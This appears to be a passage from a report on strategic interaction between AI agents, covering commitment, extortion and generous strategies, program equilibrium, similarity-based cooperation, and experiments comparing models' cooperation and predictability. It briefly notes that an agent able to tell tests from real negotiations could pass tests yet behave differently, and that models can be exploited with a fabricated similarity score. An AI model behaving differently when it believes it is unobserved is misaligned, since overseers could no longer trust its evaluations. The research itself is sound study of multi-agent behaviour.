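If the Gemini agent alone knew its partner's habit, it could choose the arrow too. But if both agents knew and both switched, they would fail to match again, like the two agents with different date formats. So the outcome depends on which side has the knowledge as well as how much there is. A further view of dealings between agents starts from this pattern. It is especially concerned with asymmetric predictability, in which one side can predict the other much better than it can be predicted, though the better predictor does not always get the better outcome.

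### When being predictable pays

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose each gets 3 points if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and get 0. When neither can predict the other and both reason alike, each drives straight with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. They crash in four games out of nine and average 1.67 points each.

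Suppose the first driver visibly locks her steering wheel. The second driver can now predict her perfectly, and his best response is to swerve, which gets him 1 instead of 0 and gets her 5. He would have done better on average if he had been unable to see the lock and she had known that he couldn't see it. Schelling, who described focal points, also made this kind of commitment central to the study of bargaining. He argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options. The other side has to see the commitment in time, and it has to be hard to undo. If both drivers lock their wheels at the same moment, they will crash.

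Economists call the side that commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The leader chooses the policy π that earns it the most once the follower has responded:

maximise U₁(π, BR(π))

Here U₁ is the leader's payoff and BR(π) is the follower's best response to π. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16 in equilibrium. If one firm visibly fixes its output at 6 first, the other's best response is to make 3, so the first earns 18 and the second earns 9.

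Leading can also hurt the side that leads, as in matching pennies. The table compares four games when neither side can predict the other and when the first side commits to a single action that the second side sees.

| Game | Neither can predict the other | First side commits to its best single action |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1.67 each | 5 and 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0 each | −1 and 1 |
| Ten identical levers | 0.1 each | 1 and 1 |
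| One-round prisoner's dilemma | 1 each | 1 and 1 |

A visible action helps the side that takes it only if the other side's best response is good for that side. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the other side's best response is to defect, whatever action it sees.

Bargaining resembles chicken. If the seller's agent in the laptop negotiation could visibly commit to refusing anything below $1,190, the buyer's agent would gain $10 by accepting and nothing by walking away. The seller's agent would need a good estimate of the buyer's limit, but it would not need to predict the buyer's offers. If the limit were $1,150, the same commitment would prevent a deal that both sides wanted.

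### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, a player can commit without announcing anything, because its counterpart can learn the policy from experience. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how much a player can gain this way. They studied a game of indefinite length with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). One player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run average scores, whatever the other does, for example:

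own score − 1 = 3 × (other's score − 1)

Mutual defection earns each player 1, so this player gains three times as much above that level as the opponent does. Press and Dyson call such a strategy extortionate. The player cooperates with the probabilities in the second column below, which depend only on the previous round.

| Previous round (extortioner, counterpart) | Probability of cooperating next | Change from the previous round | (Own points − 1) − 3 × (other's points − 1) |
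|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the change from the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, to its next probability of cooperating. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it also averages zero, which gives the equation. The counterpart's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they cannot change this relation. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, which is why the wider class is called "zero-determinant strategies". They also show that a longer memory gives the counterpart no advantage.

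The counterpart does control how large the two scores are. If it always defects, both players score 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds on average and scores 3.73, while the counterpart scores 1.91.

A counterpart that only adapts, moving towards whatever has earned it more, tends to end up cooperating fully. Each change that raises its own score raises the extortioner's gain three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortioner with a factor of 5 instead of 3. In every run, the adapting player reached its maximum score of 1.59 and the extortioner reached 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. A higher factor also pushes the counterpart's best score towards 1, leaving it little reason to cooperate, which limits how high a factor the extortioner can usefully set.

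A counterpart that recognises that the extortioner chose its policy and might change it can instead refuse to cooperate. If it always defects, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing can benefit the counterpart only if the extortioner notices and might change its policy. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, the counterpart still does best by cooperating. Predicting the extortioner perfectly therefore doesn't protect the counterpart unless the extortioner also predicts, or finds out, that the counterpart will refuse.

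Some zero-determinant strategies fix the other player's average score at a chosen level between 1 and 3. For instance, a player who cooperates with probabilities 4/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 after the four outcomes in the table holds the other's average at exactly 2. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know this mathematics could reach a fairer arrangement by agreeing to hold each other's score at 3, and each could punish a breach.

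People often refuse extortion even when refusal costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, without being told what kind of opponent they faced. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the two extortionate programs and in 67.7% with the two "generous" programs, which were not designed to finish ahead. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. This ranking may depend on the conditions, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported that extortion can outperform generosity.

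### Why generous strategies can spread

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replied to Press and Dyson by asking what happens in a population where players copy successful strategies. A generous strategy also fixes a relation between the two scores, but it measures them against 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, and leaves its user further below that level. With the payoffs used here, one such strategy enforces

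3 − own score = 3 × (3 − other's score)

The generous player and its counterpart each get 3 if the counterpart always cooperates. If the counterpart always defects, it gets 2.23 instead of 3, and the generous player gets 0.69. Combining this equation with the extortioner's gives the average score of each strategy against the other and against itself.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
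|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous player earns | 1.5 | 3 |

The extortioner wins their direct match by 2.5 to 1.5. But a generous newcomer among extortioners scores more than they score against each other, and an extortionate newcomer among generous players scores less than they do. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations showed the same pattern, starting from extortion and moving towards generosity. Extortion did well only in very small populations. Extortioners that recognised one another could avoid mutual defection, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

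This reply depends on strategies meeting copies of themselves and spreading when they earn more. It is little help to a small firm whose agent must deal repeatedly with one dominant supplier. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion can succeed if extortioners stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their counterparts. The slower side then acts as a Stackelberg leader, even if the faster side is better at learning.

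### Programs that read each other's code

Two players can cooperate even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if each can see the other's whole policy. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which reads the other program's source code and then chooses a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

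*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, now called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program earns at most 1. Only a policy that responds to the other player's choice can make defection unprofitable, so a single visible action could not achieve this.

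However, CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

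Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so it would be true that both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The result for DupocBots follows from a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

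A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies it.

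Reading each other's code does not determine how the players divide the gains. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Programs can also be in equilibrium when they give one player more. For example, one player might always cooperate and average 2, while the other cooperates only two times in three and averages 3.67. Tennenholtz's theorem covers any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves.

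Language models can already read short programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the strategies when comments and revealing class names were removed, and for 84% when every name was scrambled. They also had agents write programs to play each other, but those agents all ran on one model, Kimi K2, and could read each other's code from the previous round.

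Partial information about another agent's program may not be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the pure-strategy equilibria lead to the same outcomes as if neither program could observe anything. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. This problem can remain even when an agent is tested from outside, because an agent that can distinguish a test from a real negotiation may pass every test and still behave differently in the negotiation.

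### Cooperation from a similarity score

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, show that, in principle, two players can do without each other's code if they see one reliable number for how different their policies are. In their example, mutual cooperation earns 3 each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player picks a threshold θ and cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is

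|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise, drawn separately for each player and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose the first player lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can sometimes defect. It now cooperates 80% of the time, but the other player also sees a larger difference and cooperates only 90% of the time. The first player's average falls from 3 to 2.9, so the change does not pay.

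As with programs, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In experiments on a more complex version of the game, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained neural networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies. Pairs of these networks then learned by responding to each other, and 26 of 28 pairs ended in partial cooperation. Without that initial training, pairs generally ended in mutual defection.

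Language models often respond to a similarity score without such training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Some models treated similarity as evidence of what the other player would do. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that its own choice could not affect the other player's.

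Kundu and colleagues then had five models from four developers play with similarity scores calculated from their answers to test questions. With scores based on moral questions or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores based on a very hard exam, where their answers differed more, they achieved almost none. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated in response to high scores that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls. A counterpart could exploit models like these by inventing a high score.

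### What hidden prompts and weights prevent

Agents from different companies rarely meet the conditions for any of these forms of cooperation, because neither side can see the other's prompts or model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A seller's agent can write that it will never go below $1,150, but that statement alone is a weak commitment, because the buyer's agent cannot check whether the prompt contains that rule or whether someone can change it during the negotiation.

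Program equilibrium requires access to the code that will make the decision. For a language-model agent, that includes the weights, prompts and surrounding software, and each side must be sure that the version it reads is the one that will run. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if two neural networks read each other, at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself. The proofs that work for a few lines of code are far from feasible at that scale.

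A similarity score reveals much less, but someone both sides trust still has to calculate it, and it must reflect how the agents will behave in this deal. Running on the same model does not guarantee that two agents will behave alike. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same base model, numerical precision, prompts and surrounding software. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions even when they run on the same model.

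An agent can extort another without access to its prompt or weights. It only has to keep to its policy for long enough, against a counterpart that sees the payoffs and adapts to them. Hiding prompts and weights therefore does more to block cooperation through mutual transparency than to prevent extortion in long-running dealings.

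## How far models from different developers differ, and how long the differences last

An agent that cannot read its counterpart's prompt or weights may still know or guess which company's model it is dealing with. If models from different developers behave differently, this knowledge could replace many rounds of observation, provided the differences persist under the instructions in the counterpart's prompt and after the developer's next update.

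### Similar at coordination, far apart on cooperation

The broadest evidence comes from Affonso, who had 25 models from seven developers make 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials of 38 games. The coefficient of variation across models (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 0.06 for how often they coordinated and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess.

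Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 over ten games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The standard deviation of the published rates for all 25 models is about half their mean. People cooperate in roughly 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of the models' range.

A counterpart's developer therefore seems to matter most in games where each side has a reason to defect. But two models with similar coordination scores may still pick different conventions. A cooperative model also won't necessarily demand less when bargaining, since the share that models demanded in Affonso's bargaining games had little to do with how often they cooperated elsewhere.

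### What a counterpart could do with the difference

A model that cooperates half the time may be reciprocating or choosing at random, so its average cooperation rate is a poor guide to its policy. Affonso therefore calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated, and how often after its opponent defected. He also recorded cooperation round by round in the ten-round games.

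| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators, since they play much like tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, since they almost never forgive. This distinction is weak for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179. The distinction is much clearer for two cheaper models. Gemini 3 Flash forgave 0.3% of 1,875 defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 forgave 5.1% of 2,370.

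The stronger models differ more clearly in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine. Its 57% cooperation rate is an average over all opponents, including some that always defect, so its rate with a partner that has always cooperated is probably closer to 93%. Such a partner could expect about 4.7 points from defecting in round ten and 2.8 from cooperating. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction.

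Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten. Suppose it cooperates for nine rounds with anyone who does the same and then defects. In the earlier ten-round example, this was the best response to tit-for-tat and left the tit-for-tat player with 27 points. An agent that expected the final defection would have no reason to cooperate after round eight. It could defect in rounds nine and ten and earn 30 points to Gemini's 25, and its three-point gain over tit-for-tat would depend entirely on predicting that one move.

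A player can gain little against GPT-5 Nano, because tit-for-tat already scores within a point of the best response to constant defection. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the oddest case, because it cooperated less often after its counterpart cooperated (14.3% of the time) than after its counterpart defected (22.2%). At those rates, a counterpart that always defects would average about 1.9 points a round in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and one that always cooperates would average about 0.4.

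### The developer's name as a guide

In Affonso's data on 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation rates, and differences between models of the same developer account for the rest. OpenAI's eight models cooperate at rates from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

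Much of this variation follows the sequence of releases. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. A prediction of GPT-5 Mini's behavior based on GPT-4o Mini's would have been badly wrong.

The trends don't predict much either. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Like the other frontier models, these four had only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, but the 95% intervals for the two Gemini models don't overlap.

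Cheap and frontier models are also hard to compare because the two groups faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, and 72% of the moves it responded to were cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played against itself and 15 other mostly cheap models, and only 50% of the moves it responded to were cooperative. If Haiku had faced as much cooperation as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 40%. So around a third of the gap between the two models' cooperation rates may be due to their opponents. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate would have stayed near 2% regardless of its opponents.

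Affonso also tested whether models from one developer reason in similar words. For each model he compared its average distance from the developer's other models, a, with its average distance from everyone else's, b. The silhouette score is

(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the developer's models form a tight cluster, and a negative score means a model is closer to other companies' models. The overall score was 0.001. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's averaged −0.60. When Affonso removed Anthropic's models, models from the same developer were no closer together than models from different developers.

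Earlier results show that such profiles can become outdated within a year. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), where models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played each other, Anthropic's model cooperated again 63% of the time after its opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's. The Claude models that Affonso tested less than a year later forgave fewer than one defection in ten. Different rules may explain part of the change, since the earlier matches had no fixed length.

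An exact model name may not be enough to predict how a counterpart will behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can redirect such a name to an updated version without telling anyone, so within months a record of a counterpart's behaviour may no longer describe the model behind the name.

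### How far a prompt can override the model

Affonso gave his models no system prompt, so his results describe their default behavior. Companies that deploy agents add instructions. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) measured how much difference these make, using a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Four models each wrote 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 each under an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral instruction, then turned them into code. Strategies played only against others from the same model, in matches of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the share of moves on which the strategies cooperated when they played against the same model's cooperative strategies.

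| Model | Aggressive instruction | Neutral instruction | Cooperative instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

One instruction moved GPT-5.4 Mini across almost the whole scale. The four models differed by up to 60 percentage points in how far they complied with an aggressive instruction, so a counterpart would gain a good deal from knowing which model it faced. It would gain nothing from knowing this if the instruction were cooperative. Among the three models other than GPT-5.4 Mini, the two furthest apart both come from Google, so knowing only the developer would not have helped much.

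A model's default behavior also seems to change when it is asked for a whole strategy instead of one move at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's neutral strategies always cooperated with cooperative strategies, but when it chose each move separately in Affonso's games, it cooperated only 54% of the time after its opponent had cooperated.

Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents in which higher-earning types spread by imitation until one type took over. The populations began with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. When the models had written their strategies from a direct prompt, the aggressive type took over in 24% of runs on average. The figure was 51% both when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and when the models criticised and rewrote their first attempts. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, it ranged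 from 32% to 53% across models. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the developer the strongest correlate of the outcome, but in these mostly aggressive populations the kind of prompt mattered at least as much.

In the simulations, how closely a newer Claude model matched an older one depended on the starting population. With the direct prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive takeovers occurred in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the 4% that the original benchmark reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an aggressive majority at the start, the figures were 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for 3.5 Sonnet.

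Other experiments also show that models respond differently to the same instruction. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had three models write strategies for either selfish or collective aims. In all three games, the choice of aim changed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies less than those of Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) found that identical instructions to be rational pushed some model families in opposite directions.

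A one-line persona can even backfire. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game against copies of themselves after being told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At most payoff scales, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B cooperated 68 percentage points more often when told it was selfish than when told it was cooperative. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so Qwen may have interpreted "cooperative" as helping the interrogators, but the researchers did not test this.

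Details that should not matter can have effects just as large. When Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the game's logic unchanged, cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same persona as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by as much as 76 points and another model's by 1 point. The larger shifts exceed most of the gaps between developers in Affonso's data.

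Personas often influence behaviour less than either the model or the task does. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports that in three games with a shared structure, the story around the game explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the assigned persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network on open models from different developers. With four models in the network, the model behind an account explained 32% of the variance in comments per post, and the persona 6%. A classifier could identify the model from the wording of its posts with 92% accuracy, but the persona with only 33%. An agent might therefore be able to recognise a counterpart's model from its messages, but its instructions would be much harder to infer. An explicit instruction about how to play can outweigh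 the model's default behaviour.

### Newer models in mixed groups

Most of these experiments paired a model with fixed programs or with itself. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) put five models from different developers into mixed groups: Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. To reach that target with equal contributions, each player would put in 20 units, or 2 a round.

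When playing with copies of itself, every model except Grok paid roughly its equal share at every positive risk. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and the payment protected nothing. When told that only their own final cash payoff mattered, Claude cut its payment at zero risk from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini from 20.0 to 1.4, but Grok still paid about 37.

The averages don't show how differently Qwen and Gemini played the last round, which mattered in mixed groups. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When the group entered the last round needing one more equal share from each player to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, and Gemini did so 0.1% of the time. Groups of six Geminis always reached the target, but groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

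The models did respond to some differences. In a group with five Groks, which overpaid, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its own payment to 10.5 units. But the Geminis did not allow for Qwen's missing payment, which typically left the pool at 118. If one Gemini had expected this and paid 2 more units, the group would have reached the target, and at p = 0.9 that Gemini would have kept 18 units instead of an expected 2.

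However, a partner could not safely have decided to make the extra payment just from knowing that it was playing with Qwen. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases from the prompt that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment in groups of its own copies rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and those groups began to reach the target. A partner that still expected Qwen to fall short would then have paid extra unnecessarily.

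## Whether an agent can predict an unfamiliar counterpart

Removing two phrases from a prompt can nearly double what a model pays, so the name of a counterpart's model is a poor basis for predicting its behavior. An agent could instead study how the counterpart behaved in earlier dealings or, if both run on the same model, consider what it would do in the counterpart's place. Researchers have tested both methods, and studying past behavior works better.

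### Forecasts from a few earlier games

Shapira and colleagues built a predictor for agents that were new to it and tested it on two games. In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. In most versions, the money loses value with each round of delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and either can walk away.

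The predictor works from a table in which each row describes one decision by an agent. A row contains the rules of the game, the round, the offers so far and a numerical summary of the messages, but nothing the agents kept private. Its last entry records what the agent did next. Up to 3,000 rows come from the 13 models that played under identical prompts. The rest come from K earlier games of the target agent, and a marker identifies them as that agent's. TabPFN, a model for tabular data, takes in all these rows and predicts the missing last entry of a new one. It can therefore combine what agents generally do with what this one has done, without retraining for each new agent.

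The researchers then added a second kind of information to each row. They gave a small language model with one to two billion parameters, which they call the observer, the rules, offers and messages and asked it what the agent would do. They discarded its answer and kept its hidden state, a long list of numbers the model had computed internally by the point where it would answer. For comparison, they asked a much larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make a prediction from the current game and the same K earlier games.

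They scored forecasts of acceptance and refusal by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They scored forecasts of the next offer's size by R², the share of the variation in offers that the forecasts explain. Always guessing the average offer scores 0, and worse forecasts score below 0. The table gives the results with 16 earlier games.

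| Predictor | Acceptance, bargaining (AUC) | Acceptance, negotiation (AUC) | Next offer, bargaining (R²) | Next offer, negotiation (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table without observer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Table with best observer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Large model asked directly | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.3 | 0.51 |

The observer raises AUC by 4 to 5 points. When two agents divide $10,000, it cuts the typical error in forecasting an offer from $552 to $473. It doesn't clearly help with offers in the negotiation game, where the earlier offers already predict the next one well. The large model did worst on all four measures, and its forecasts of bargaining offers were less accurate than guessing the same amount every time.

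Seeing a counterpart's earlier games helped more in bargaining than in negotiation. In bargaining, the best AUC was 0.67 with no earlier games, 0.72 with two, 0.75 with four, 0.79 with eight and 0.83 with sixteen. From two games on, each doubling added about 4 points, with no sign of levelling off. In negotiation, one version of the predictor reached 0.81 with no earlier games and only 0.85 with sixteen. A buyer's agent could therefore forecast a stranger's acceptances fairly well from how other agents behave, but an agent dividing a sum with a partner gains much more from that partner's own record.

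A predictor with a high AUC can still lead an agent to make the wrong offer, because AUC only measures how well the predictor ranks offers by their chance of acceptance. Suppose the laptop buyer, who would pay up to $1,200, has one offer left. If the seller would accept $950 with probability 0.5 and $1,000 with probability 0.6, the lower offer gives the buyer a larger average gain ($125 against $120). A predictor that squared every true probability would have the same AUC as one that left them unchanged, but it would put these two at 0.25 and 0.36, and a buyer that relied on it would offer $1,000.

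Shapira and colleagues also did not test whether the method transfers to a developer whose models are missing from the table, which is the case that matters most here. The predictor worked on agents with prompts and code unlike those it had learned from, and on newer models than any of the 13 in the table. But all 91 test agents ran on Google models, and four of the 13 models also came from Google. The agents are also less varied than their number suggests, because 34 student teams built them and each revised version counts separately. No agent used the forecasts to bargain, so the results cannot show whether the forecasts lead to better deals.

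### What a direct question misses

A small model's hidden state is more useful for prediction than a large model's answer, partly because the table contains thousands of decisions by other agents, which the large model did not receive. But the hidden state also predicted better than the small model's own answer. In bargaining, without any other information, the small model's stated chance of acceptance had an AUC of 0.59, and its hidden state had 0.70.

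*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports a similar gap in open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models played repeated two-choice games, a three-player form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers fitted linear formulas to estimate facts about the opponents, such as which card an opponent held, from the models' hidden states. In four of five comparisons, the formulas were more accurate than the models' answers to a direct question. The exception was the secret word in the word game, where the researchers had to use a cruder method. For an opponent's fixed action probabilities, a formula fitted to the history of moves alone was almost as accurate as one fitted to the hidden state, so in that case the hidden state may contain little more than a count of past moves.

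A company could use this method without access to its counterpart's model. It would run a small open model beside its own agent and feed that model the public conversation. It would also need a large record of other agents' past decisions to match the model's hidden states with outcomes. The hidden information is not fully reliable. In the repeated games, it gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds and drifted further from Bayes' rule as play went on.

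### Good play without good forecasts

An agent can do well against a counterpart without predicting it. Xie and colleagues could measure the two separately in their hide-and-seek game because the opponents were programs. For every round, the researchers could look up the program's probability of choosing each place and, if the program modeled the other player, its prediction of what that player would do. They scored a language model separately on its points, its forecasts of the program's choices, and its estimates of the program's predictions.

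When there are only two places to choose from, as in matching pennies, a tiny error can lead to the wrong action if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of one half, for example if the program will go left with probability 0.51 and the model estimates 0.49. A large error does no harm as long as the estimate is on the correct side.

Training improved one model's play but left its forecasts poor. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on recorded games labelled with the right action. Its average score per fifty-round match against the most sophisticated training opponent rose about 16 points as seeker, to 2.3, and about 13 points as hider, to −1.2. A version with a longer answer format, which also scored better after training, then forecast the programs' moves in six recorded matches. Its average squared error was 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always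 answering "one half".

Training the model on forecasts instead of actions worked much better, but only when the prompt described the program's type and settings. With that description, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. On a fresh set of matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. Further training with the description missing from half the examples reduced the error without it to 0.034, about a third lower than the same amount of training with the description always present, but made forecasts of the simplest learning program worse. An agent that meets another company's agent gets no such description, so the results without it are the relevant ones.

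GPT-5.4 had the same difficulty. Arithmetic was not the cause, since it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases when given the exact rules by which the programs update their beliefs. When given the program's true belief, it had chosen the best action 96.3% of the time, but that takes little reasoning, because in either role the model can simply do what the program does not expect. A hiding program avoids the place where it expects the model to look, and a seeking program goes where it expects the model to hide.

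The hard part was inferring that expectation from past moves. GPT-5.4's average squared error on this was about twice that of a constant guess (0.027 against 0.013). Asking GPT-5.4 to state the program's belief before forecasting the move did not reliably improve the forecast.

Inference may fail partly because models abandon correct conclusions. Das and Dube followed the small DeepSeek model's reasoning sentence by sentence as it tried to identify its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in the same round. It also expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not it was right. Some of the errors were unavoidable, because the prompt contained only the last ten rounds and several types of opponent could have produced the same ten.

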